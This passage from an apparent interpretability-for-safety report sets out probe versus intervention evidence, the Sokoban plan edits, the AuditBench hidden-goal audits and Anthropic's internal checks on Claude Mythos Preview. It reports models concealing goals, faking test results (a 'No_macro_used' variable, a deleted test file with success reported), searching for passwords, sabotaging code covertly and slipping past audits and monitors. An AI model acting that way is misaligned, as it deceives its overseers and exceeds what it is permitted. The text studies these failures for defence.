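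## Does reading a goal show that it drives behaviour?

A probe can predict a model's behaviour perfectly by reading a signal that plays no part in producing that behaviour. Whether a probe should reassure anyone therefore depends on whether its readings are evidence of what causes the behaviour.

### Two signals that always agree

Imagine a variant of CoinRun in which half the levels run to the right and half to the left, with the coin always beside the wall at the far end. Suppose a trained agent's activations include two numbers. The first, a, is +1 if the wall is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The second, b, gives the direction of the coin in the same way. The agent moves according to

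move = sign(1·a + 0·b)

where +1 means right and −1 means left. It ignores the coin completely.

A researcher who doesn't know this formula trains a probe on b to predict the agent's moves. Because a = b in every level, the probe is always right, and the agent appears to be pursuing the coin. But when the researcher sets b to zero, the agent moves as before. Setting a to zero leaves it with no direction to move in.

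Suppose somebody puts the coin at the opposite end in a share *q* of the levels. The probe gets the move wrong in exactly those levels, so its accuracy falls to 1 − *q*. If *q* is 0.5, the probe is no better than guessing, while a probe on *a* would still be right every time.

The probe on b was a good detector for levels like those in training. It was useless for editing, since changing b does not change behaviour. It also failed when the wall and the coin were in different places, which is the situation that matters most for goal misgeneralization. Correlation can therefore be enough for detection while conditions stay the same, but both editing and detection under changed conditions need evidence of causation.

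Ablation is not a perfect test of causation either. Consider a second agent, which follows

move = sign(a + b)

When both signals, a and b, are +1, setting either to zero leaves a sum of 1, so the agent still goes right. A researcher who ablated one signal at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although together they decide every move. Setting b to −3 would reveal its influence, because the agent would go left.

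### Three levels of evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply a standard distinction from the study of causation to claims about a model's internals. Association means that two things occur together. Intervention means changing one and seeing whether the other changes. A counterfactual concerns a single case: would the outcome have been different if something had been changed? Their running example is refusal. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.)

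| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal here | Whether the model uses this layer to refuse |
| Intervention | Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
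| Counterfactual | Would different activations have made the model refuse this particular jailbreak? | The change would have prevented this failure | Whether it would prevent any other |

If y is the model's response and h its activations, the first two questions are whether

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

and whether

p(y | do(h := h̃)) ≠ p(y)

The "do" means the researcher sets h to a chosen value h̃, instead of waiting for cases where h happens to have that value. In the CoinRun variant, b passes the first test but fails the second.

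Whether a hidden goal caused a particular incident is a counterfactual question. Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable at present. Researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt, but the answer still depends on which other parts of the network they hold fixed.

Researchers often describe their results more strongly than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as going beyond the evidence. They judged this partly from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so some of the apparent overstatement may be conventional wording. Even so, a statement that a model "represents" a goal may mean only that somebody trained a successful probe.

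### A handle is not a concept

Steering is an intervention, so it provides stronger evidence than a probe does, but Joshi and colleagues argue that it proves less than people often infer. A vector that makes a model more honest when added might still combine several concepts or work by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, cites an experiment that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all induced the same behaviour, so inducing the behaviour doesn't single out any one of them as the model's own concept.

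This matters for detection as well as editing. A developer might find a vector that makes a model seek power, then monitor the model's activations for movement along it. If the model's power-seeking would normally arise through a different mechanism, the monitor could miss it.

Joshi and colleagues also propose that different uses need different degrees of precision about the model's variables. For example, suppose a model has separate variables for honesty (t) and politeness (p), but a researcher recovers only two mixtures of them:

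m₁ = t + p and m₂ = t − p

A classifier for honesty can still work, because t = (m₁ + m₂)/2. But an editor who mistakes m₁ for honesty and raises it by 2, leaving m₂ alone, will raise both honesty and politeness by 1. In their scheme, classification can tolerate mixtures like these, steering needs at least the right group of related variables, and editing a piece of knowledge needs the individual variables. They leave the precision each use requires to future experiments, but the scheme explains why a detector that works well may still mislead an editor.

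### How an accurate probe ends up pointing the wrong way

In the CoinRun variant, the researcher was unlucky to choose b, but even a probe that can draw on every activation may rely on something the network doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, gives the example that a probe may predict a word's part of speech by detecting how common the word is.

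*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes another cause, which lies in how researchers fit probes. The simplest method is ordinary least squares. If the directions in the activations are uncorrelated with each other, it gives direction i the weight

wᵢ = cᵢ/vᵢ

where cᵢ is the direction's covariance with the target and vᵢ is its variance. Suppose the target has a variance of 1, and the network uses a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.8. That direction gets a weight of 0.8. Another direction has nothing to do with the target and hardly varies, with a variance of 0.0001. In a limited sample it might, by chance, have a covariance of 0.0002, which is a correlation of only 0.02. Its weight is 2.

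The probe remains accurate, because the unused direction varies so little that it barely affects the score. But anyone who steers along the probe's weights will push the activations mainly in the unused direction. Ridge regression reduces the problem by adding a penalty λ:

wᵢ = cᵢ/(vᵢ + λ)

With λ = 0.01, the weights become 0.79 and 0.02, so the probe points almost entirely along the direction that the network uses.

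The experiments in *Pretty Linear Liars* fit this account. Ordinary least-squares probes could read the target, but interventions along their directions did not have the expected effects. Ridge probes were largely faithful when the researchers chose the penalty by testing interventions. But sampling noise can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary least-squares probes also failed on a toy transformer when the researchers used every possible example.

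*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to compare the features a probe relies on with those that the model's output is sensitive to. Ablating features in both groups changed the model's output much more often than ablating the same number of random features. Ablating features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. Someone who edits a model to remove a bad goal and checks the edit by running the probe again could therefore find that the probe no longer detects the goal, even though the model still pursues it.

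### Readable without being steerable

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether a signal that generalises well also controls behaviour. They used the realization effect from behavioural economics, in which people tend to take more risks after a loss on paper and fewer after a loss that has been settled.

Walsh and Barkett gave Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was still open or already settled. At layer 18, they subtracted the average activations for open outcomes from those for settled ones. The settled prompt scored higher along the resulting direction in 91.1% of 756 new pairs, and in 80.6% of the 324 pairs that asked the model to make a risky choice.

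They then steered the model along this direction while it chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs at the four positive steering strengths, but it also rose by about 12 francs when they steered the opposite way. If the direction controlled the wager, steering the opposite way should have lowered it. The median change was zero at every strength, and the model's stated appetite for risk barely changed. Across prompts, the gap between settled and open scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the gap in wagers.

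Steering along the direction did weakly affect how the model labelled situations. When the researchers asked it to label each situation as settled or open, steering by +100 raised the share it labelled settled from 14% to 20%, and steering by −100 lowered it to 12%. Some of those prompts accidentally contained the instructions twice, so Walsh and Barkett treat this as a diagnostic check. The model may use the signal to describe a situation without using it to decide what to bet.

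The researchers changed activations in only one layer of one model, and only at the final token. Steering several layers might have worked. Or Gemma's wagers may never have depended on whether a loss was settled, in which case the direction had nothing to control. In a wider test with 25 models, the answers changed with how Walsh and Barkett described earlier gains and losses, but not in the human pattern. Under either explanation, an alignment researcher could not have predicted from the probe's success on new prompts that the intervention would fail.

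### Steerable without being readable

Nadaf expected to find more cases like this but mostly found the opposite. He used function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. To compute one, he averaged a model's activations over 15 prompts with worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without examples. He then added the difference to the model's activations while it processed a new case.

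Nadaf used the logit lens to test whether the answer was readable. The lens applies a model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer. It needs no training and shows which words the model would favour if the computation stopped there. Nadaf checked whether the right answer was among the top ten tokens. He ran 12 tasks on each of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 72 combinations in all, and counted a success rate above 10% as working.

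| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens works | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

The gap was widest when Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to name a word's first letter. Steering succeeded 96.0% of the time, while the logit lens found the answer 4.7% of the time at its best layer. Nadaf argues that a function vector encodes an instruction, such as "give the first letter", that later layers carry out. This would explain why the vectors usually worked best in early layers, while answers became readable only in late ones.

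Some of the gap comes from the choice of decoder. A small nonlinear probe found the first letter 0.493 of the time in the same model, and it could read five of the ten cases that had been unreadable. The scoring was also uneven, because a steered answer counted as correct if it contained the expected text anywhere in the first few tokens. That test is lenient when the expected text is a single letter, so the 0.960 may be too high. Every decoder Nadaf tried failed on the other five cases, but a larger one might succeed.

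Nadaf also trained probes on shuffled labels as a control, which kept him from reporting six false discoveries. On the task of naming an object's colour, the nonlinear probe put the right answer in its top ten at least 82% of the time in every model. But the probes trained on shuffled labels did as well or better, because there are few common colours and a top-ten list covers most of them.

These results suggest that monitoring with a standard tool can miss something that redirects a model. But they come from tasks with very short answers and from vectors that a researcher added by hand, so they don't show that the tool would also miss a goal learned in training.

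### Features that detect and features that produce

Sparse autoencoders make the difference between reading and steering unusually concrete, because one part of the autoencoder reads the activations and another writes them:

a = f(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·a + b_dec

The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up a direction for each feature. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as the detecting half and the decoder as the generating half. Researchers usually name a feature after the text that activates it, so the name describes what the encoder detects. But they steer with the decoder's direction, and adding that direction is not guaranteed to produce the named concept.

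*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) sorts features by whether they mainly respond to the input or mainly affect the output. Nadaf cites its finding that the two properties "rarely co-occur". Segerie's worry about features that only recognise guns concerned the first kind. Conversely, a feature that makes a model deceptive might not respond to stories about deception. According to the paper, earlier attempts to steer with sparse autoencoders gave weak results because researchers had picked features that were good at recognising a concept. Choosing features by their effect on the output worked better.

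A search for bad goals that starts with text about bad behaviour is likely to find features that recognise such behaviour. These features can still be useful, since recognising a situation is often part of acting on it. But someone editing a model's goals should start from the model's behaviour and work back to the features that change it.

### Rewriting a Sokoban agent's plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest causal test of a plan inside a trained network. The agent it studies plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. A careless push can make a level impossible to solve, so planning helps. The agent's designers gave it no planning procedure or model of how the puzzle works, so it could learn these only from reward.

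Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would have to contain two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. They trained linear probes to predict these facts using only the 32 numbers the network keeps for that square at each layer. These probes did far better than probes given the same square of the puzzle itself, so the network had already computed much of the answer.

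The researchers next read all the squares together. The predicted moves usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, often before the agent had moved. Paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced an obvious but blocked route with a longer one. When they made the agent wait five steps before acting, the decoded plan better predicted what it eventually did.

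All of this is still association. To test causation, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route, in which the agent normally took the short one. They changed the 32 numbers g at selected squares by adding a probe's weights for the answer they wanted:

g′ = g + w

The researchers added the weights for "never" on the short route and, at the start of the long route, the weights for the direction that led along it. An intervention succeeded only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. As a control, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size. The table gives the average success rates on 200 levels of each type.

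| What the researchers redirected | Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's own path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The path of a box | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The control with random vectors is necessary because almost any disturbance on the short route sometimes put the agent off it. Results varied widely between random vectors. The trained vectors worked much better, and in the examples shown, the plan decoded afterwards had also changed to the long route. The agent also began to benefit from extra thinking time at around the point in training when its plans became readable.

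This is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plan the probes read. It also bears on Wentworth's proposal, because the agent's planning resembles a search from both ends at once, which nobody built in. However, Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route but not its goal, and it kept putting the boxes on the targets. Retargeting the agent would mean directing the same search at a different goal, and the experiment doesn't show whether the network has a separate place where that could be done.

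### Moving the goal inside a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports a similar test on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with published weights, with much less clear results. The researchers used probes to locate the goal and to reconstruct a rough version of the model's map of the grid, then checked whether the model's mistakes made sense on that map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map.

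That suggests the model often pursued the goal sensibly using a faulty map of the grid. But a map with random errors would also make some wrong moves look right, and overall the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one. The researchers therefore needed an intervention to test the faulty-map explanation.

The researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed only in the position of the goal or of the agent, and chose pairs in which no move was good in both grids. To make sure the model understood the task, they used only pairs in which it moved correctly in both grids before patching. They then copied its activations from one grid's run into the other's. If these activations included whatever determined the model's choice, it should have made the move that suited the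 grid they came from.

Patching a single layer did not change the model's move in any of 456 attempts, which covered three layers and four sets of tokens, including the cells that had changed and the positions where the probes had succeeded. Patching every layer at once did change the move. In a control where both grids called for the same move, patching left it unchanged in all 144 attempts, so the procedure wasn't simply disrupting the model.

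Replacing all the activations for the grid at every layer is close to giving the model a different grid, so the success of that test is less informative than it seems. The failures with single layers are informative but ambiguous. The researchers interpret them as a sign that the goal's location is spread across layers, so the untouched layers still supply the old location, much as a made up for the loss of b in the second CoinRun agent. But the probes may instead be reading a copy that the model doesn't use. The researchers leave open whether the representation they probe causes the behaviour.

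Patching pairs or groups of layers could help to separate these explanations. Until then, a developer could use the probes to see roughly where the model is heading but couldn't precisely redirect it. The goal in this experiment also came from the prompt. A goal learned in training may be harder to change, because a researcher can't create a matched run with a different goal just by editing the prompt.

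### What to demand before acting

Correlational evidence is enough when a probe's alarm leads only to a closer look. Even then, the developer should know that the probe works on examples unlike those used to fit it, and that it beats both a probe trained on shuffled labels and a classifier that sees only the prompt. Otherwise the probe may just be detecting the topic. More drastic responses need stronger evidence. Before discarding an expensive model, developers should change the suspicious signal and check whether the behaviour changes too. If changing the signal at one layer has no effect, it may still drive the behaviour.

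Showing that a model lacks a bad goal takes much more evidence because, as Nanda said, researchers who find nothing may have missed it. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), information that a linear probe misses may still be present in nonlinear form. In the grid experiment, a linear probe identified only 39% of the cells in 11×11 grids, while a nonlinear probe identified 76%.

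*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows how hard even a small search of this kind can be. Sion gave a language model simple symbolic mazes and looked for traces of the path it had not chosen, much as a safety researcher might look for a deceptive plan that a model had considered and rejected. His first probe was right 2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a method that used only the text and the model's choice. In a later design, a probe that could identify the chosen path could find the other by elimination. To rule this out, Sion used pairs of mazes in which the choice and the model's representations of the candidate paths were identical, but the rules, and therefore the correct answers, differed. A probe that relied only on the choice and those representations could be right in at most half the mazes. In one condition of that test, his probe scored 52.1%, which was not significantly better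 than chance.

Sion had checked that his method could detect signals he knew were present, but he still declined to conclude that the model had no trace of the other path. A developer who wants to rule out harmful goals in a model needs at least that check, preferably on models with planted goals. Knowing what does drive the model would be better still. If developers can identify a harmless goal, change it, and see behaviour change to match in situations where a harmful goal would lead to something else, they have a reason for confidence that they couldn't get from any number of probes that find nothing.

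Someone editing a model's goals needs causal evidence from the start, and the Sokoban study is a reasonable example to follow. The intervention should produce a specific predicted change, outperform random vectors of the same size, and leave the model competent at everything else. Reversing the intervention should have the opposite effect, a test that the Gemma direction failed. The editor should judge these effects by the model's behaviour in situations where the old and new goals would lead to different actions, and never by the probe used to choose the edit. Even then, they may know which activations carry a goal without knowing which weights to change.

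## How well detection works on models with planted goals

Audits of model organisms let researchers measure how often investigators find a bad goal that is definitely there.

### Human teams and the first automated audits

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published a test of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden goal was reward hacking, which means earning high scores by exploiting flaws in how training grades a model, and they trained it further to conceal that goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal. The exercise also introduced a technique in which an investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of a reply. A model that has learned to conceal its goal in its own replies may still reveal it when writing as the user.

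Human audits are hard to repeat because investigators who have learned the answer can't search for it again. Anthropic describes this exercise and several later ones in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected customers in April 2026.

| Model with a planted flaw | Investigator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained to hide its goal | Four human teams | Three teams found it |
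| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to behave oddly in ten different ways | AI agent | Found 7 of 10 |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4, trained to be subtly misaligned | AI agent, with a brief human review | Rated all four worse than comparable models |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to undermine Anthropic but not to hide it | Human and AI agent together | Found all three and flagged neither of two benign models |
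| A model that sabotages code only after several sessions with the same memory file | Anthropic's alignment audit | Missed it |

These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate. An audit that catches only 37% of bad models would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The two benign models give even weaker evidence about false alarms, because an audit that wrongly flags 78% of benign models would still clear two out of two about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

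The failure in the last row is more informative. That model behaved well until it had worked across several sessions that shared one memory file. Nobody had trained it to hide its sabotage or to avoid mentioning it. Anthropic attributes the miss to the general difficulty of finding behaviour that rarely or never occurs during an audit. Anthropic's monitoring did catch the sabotage when it happened, and its tools for checking training data flagged the data that had taught the model to do it.

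### Fifty-six models with a secret

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare methods on many more cases. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model with published weights. Some are only habits, such as flattering every user. Others are closer to learned goals, such as withholding information from users who might harm animals, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or steering conversations so that users become emotionally attached to the model.

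The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. Many of these models confessed when asked. To stop this, the researchers collected the confessions and had another model rewrite them without the secret. They then trained half the models with ordinary fine-tuning on the rewritten answers and the other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions and suppressed confessions better. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them.

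The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most tests it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. There were 16 runs with each tool on each model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
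| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing system | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools used the model's internals. They did not help the agent until the researchers added a helper model that wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers at once.

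The tools that did use internals were two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an activation oracle. On models that were trained on documents and then taught not to confess through ordinary fine-tuning, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The activation oracle and steering based on confessions helped most, while the autoencoder and the logit lens added little on any type of model. On models trained with KTO, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

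How the researchers had planted the behaviour affected the success rate more than most choices of tool did. With text continuation and a helper, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models that had ordinary fine-tuning against confession, and in 82.6% on those trained against it with KTO. The overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. Text continuation involves having a model continue a document, and the document-trained models had learned from documents describing the behaviour. Some of the tool's success may therefore come from getting a model to recite its training data, which wouldn't help with a goal that no document had described.

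The hardest models to audit were trained on conversations and then with KTO. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read internals helped most on the models that were already easiest to audit by other means. This is discouraging for anyone hoping interpretability will catch what conversation misses, although the results also depend on the investigator's skill, not only on the quality of the readings.

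### Evidence the agent couldn't use

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent then failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never checked for the cheating.

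The autoencoder did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. On the version trained on documents and then fine-tuned not to confess, the agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With the autoencoder it succeeded in 8 of 16, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But the activation oracle raised the figure to 14, and two of the tools that didn't use the model's internals raised it to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No tool that read internals helped the agent identify this, but getting the model to write user messages did, because the users it invented repeatedly said they worked at Anthropic.

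Steering towards honesty made the agent worse for a different reason. The steered models often falsely confessed to misalignment, and the agent spent its time investigating these confessions. The steering direction, derived from honest and dishonest answers, failed to make the models reliably honest, much as Joshi and colleagues would predict.

A stronger investigator might use the same readings better, and so might a more patient one. If each run has a 1 in 16 chance of finding a behaviour and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 runs will find it is

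1 − (15/16)^16 ≈ 64%

But somebody would have to test the 160 guesses those runs would produce. Sheshadri and colleagues think checking a hypothesis is much easier than coming up with the right one, so the approach may still be worthwhile.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

AuditBench's planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's activations, while a goal that emerged in ordinary training might be more diffuse. If so, tools that read internals have an advantage on models with planted behaviours, which makes their weak results on AuditBench more discouraging.

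Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, show that planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. They propose that a good model organism should display the flaw while keeping the original model's knowledge and conversational ability, and that its reasoning and activations should look natural. Many published model organisms don't meet this standard. In one set of small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, the original training reduced the naturalness score of the reasoning to 46.7% of the base model's. One of those models gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with DPO and recovered much of what the models had lost. The logit lens tended to become more useful for working out the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities improved most.

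Nineteen models from another collection showed a similar pattern. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A damaged model organism can therefore make an interpretability tool look worse than it would on a healthy model.

For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues planted biases in Llama 3.1 8B that a medical model might learn from its data. Some models were too ready to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis, others chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and others gave Asian patients low doses. The researchers trained the models only on which answer to pick, not on their reasoning. An AI investigator audited 163 of the models three times each. It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Reading the models' internals helped find the racial bias with every tool, but honesty steering again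 made the age bias harder to find.

How often a model mentioned the bias in its own reasoning best predicted whether an investigator without access to internals would succeed, with a correlation of 0.79. This probably also explains much of the success of simple questioning on other model organisms. A model trained on descriptions of its own behaviour can describe that behaviour, and the right prompt may get it to do so. A model that never mentions its goal would be harder to catch this way, and developers would most need to read its internals if it had learned to keep quiet in order to hide the goal.

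More realistic model organisms weren't consistently easier or harder to audit. Among the models with a racial bias, the activations of those that had kept more medical knowledge revealed more about the bias. Among the models with a gender bias, the activations of those that had kept more conversational ability revealed less. These are only correlations, but they mean that nobody can correct a detection rate from model organisms for realism by simply raising or lowering it.

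### What Anthropic found inside its own models

A commercial model has no known planted goal to check findings against, so developers can report only what they looked for and what they saw. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an unusually large set of internal measurements, most of them on early versions of the model. It used a sparse autoencoder, directions that represent emotions and personality traits, and an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in words and is closely related to the activation oracle.

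Anthropic used some of these measurements to find problems during training. It regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a feature linked to something like deception or reward hacking was more active than in 99% of a reference set. An automated process removed cases where the model was only reading about the subject or writing fiction, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest. In one flagged transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" became active while the model searched for files that would show how its work would be graded. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems found this way, but it never used the features directly as a training signal, which kept them fairly close to a held-out test.

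Some of the model's reasoning was visible in its internals but not in its text. In one case, the model was told to complete a task without macros. It used them anyway and added a variable to the script called "No_macro_used", set to "True". The model wrote nothing about being graded, but the verbalizer described the variable as a trick to mislead a checker. In another case, the model deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify any tests, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. According to the verbalizer, the model was thinking about a grader on about 10% of the tokens.

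A careful reader could have spotted both offences without access to the model's internals, since the macros were in the script and the test file was gone. The verbalizer added evidence of motive, which is valuable because a model that deletes a file by mistake needs a different remedy from one that does it to fool a grader. That evidence is uncertain, since Anthropic warns that verbalizers can invent details and didn't test whether thoughts about a grader had caused the behaviour in these cases.

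The tools sometimes gave different results. In the case of the deleted file, the verbalizer's output pointed to awareness of a grader, but the sparse autoencoder showed features only for knowingly breaking rules. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature. That may well be right, but then failing to find a feature for some other concern with the same autoencoder would be poor evidence that the concern was unfounded.

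Even an active feature can be misleading. While an early version of the model was searching a computer's memory for passwords, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Amplifying that feature often made the model stop and refuse to continue, which suggests that the feature wasn't simply driving the search. Anthropic thinks it represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. A monitor that treated the feature as a sign of bad intentions could therefore raise an alarm about a model that was about to refuse.

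The most useful internal measurements were of whether the model knew it was being tested. In automated audits, about 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, and in most of those the model didn't mention it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In ordinary coding sessions inside the company, the verbalizer found signs of this awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns. A separate probe for test awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

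Anthropic then suppressed the directions associated with this awareness and repeated the audits. The model cooperated more often with people trying to misuse it, but its tendencies to deceive, seek power or preserve itself changed little. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Behavioural tests alone couldn't have provided this evidence.

### Did any conclusion depend on the internals?

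Anthropic cited these results as support in its risk assessment. Its main evidence against the possibility that the model might behave well only in tests was that employees had used it for real work, under monitoring, without seeing signs of dangerous goals. The second line of evidence came from suppressing the model's awareness of tests, and Anthropic considered the two together sufficient. It admitted that it had no direct evidence that suppression would reliably reveal hidden misalignment, and it hadn't used suppression in its most realistic audits. Nanda's 2026 remark that safety arguments did not yet depend on such uses of interpretability seems fair, although Anthropic did rely on this one to some extent.

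Anthropic's later system cards make similar use of internals. The card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless actions and that its internals indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its argument about alignment risk partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low risk. It reports that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits. Any mistake in the earlier assessment would carry over to this argument.

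Audits of Mythos Preview also underestimated a fault that nobody had planted. Early versions took reckless actions to complete difficult tasks, such as searching for passwords they weren't supposed to have. Anthropic hadn't realised how serious this could be when it first let employees use them. Its automated audits were poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers, where the worst incidents happened, and the company learned about those incidents from real use. The internal measurements were mainly useful afterwards, for explaining what had gone wrong.

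### What a clean result can't rule out

Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment in Mythos Preview, meaning the pursuit of a bad goal in most situations. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes how reliable the assessment was. It points out that the audits Anthropic cited don't clearly represent the assessment Anthropic carried out, and that one of them missed a model organism as capable as Mythos.

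Anthropic would presumably reply that the missed model had a flaw that appeared only in special circumstances. The company accepts that its audits are weaker against such flaws, but considers these flaws less dangerous than a goal that is active almost everywhere. Such a goal gives investigators more chances to notice it, but it also gives the model more reason and opportunity to hide it, so the argument works only if the model is bad at keeping secrets. Anthropic was moderately confident that it was. Yet Mythos Preview was the first Anthropic model to complete secret side tasks without detection, at least occasionally, while writing out long chains of thought. Redwood Research suggests that models' supposed inability to act covertly may be the most important support for alignment risk reports in general. If so, the case for detection will weaken as models improve, even if audits get no worse.

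Rare behaviour is a problem even for a perfect detector. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of early versions covering their tracks in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, an investigator who read 10,000 similar transcripts would have a chance of only

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 1%

of seeing one. Searching for situations likely to provoke the behaviour improves the odds, but only if the investigator can guess what those situations are.

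The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was similarly cautious about its own tests, in which neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. Every model it tested could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked to, so the institute couldn't rule out that the models were behaving differently because they recognised the test.

### What detection rate does the evidence support?

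AuditBench has the most models, so its results are the best basis for estimating miss rates to replace the invented ones in the earlier filter arithmetic. Suppose again that 20% of training runs yield a bad goal and that the test wrongly flags 5% of good models.

| Type of planted behaviour | Found | Accepted models that would be bad |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0% | 20% |
| Learned from documents, best tool overall | 85% | 3.9% |
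| Learned from conversations, same tool | 31% | 15% |
| Learned from conversations and hidden with KTO, average tool | 22% | 17% |

The filter helps little on the harder models. The table also makes the test look better than the evidence supports, because the 5% false alarm rate is an assumption. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent is instructed to find one. An investigator who always makes ten guesses will make ten about a harmless model too, and AuditBench doesn't measure how many of those would seem convincing.

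Success also varied with the behaviour. Using chat alone, the agent identified the model that cares about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but the one that defers to users even when they are wrong in only 17. A goal that affects many ordinary conversations is fairly easy to find, at least when the investigator knows there is something to look for. The investigator can completely miss a goal that appears only with a particular user, on a particular kind of task or after a long shared history.

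These figures don't measure how often an agent can read goals from internals alone, because the agent could always talk to the model as well. They also don't apply to a goal that arose by itself in a model capable of hiding it. The four misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to that case, since Anthropic trained them with realistic variants of its usual process. The automated audit rated all four as worse than comparable models, but a quick human review also found worrying behaviour, though less of it, in all four comparison models.

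## What the editing of facts implies for the editing of goals

Developers who find a bad goal in an audit would like to replace it with a better one. Researchers have done little goal editing, but they have edited facts for years. For example, they can edit a language model so that it locates the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then measure how far the change spreads and how long it lasts. Their results can guide goal editing to the extent that goals resemble facts.

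### How ROME rewrites a fact

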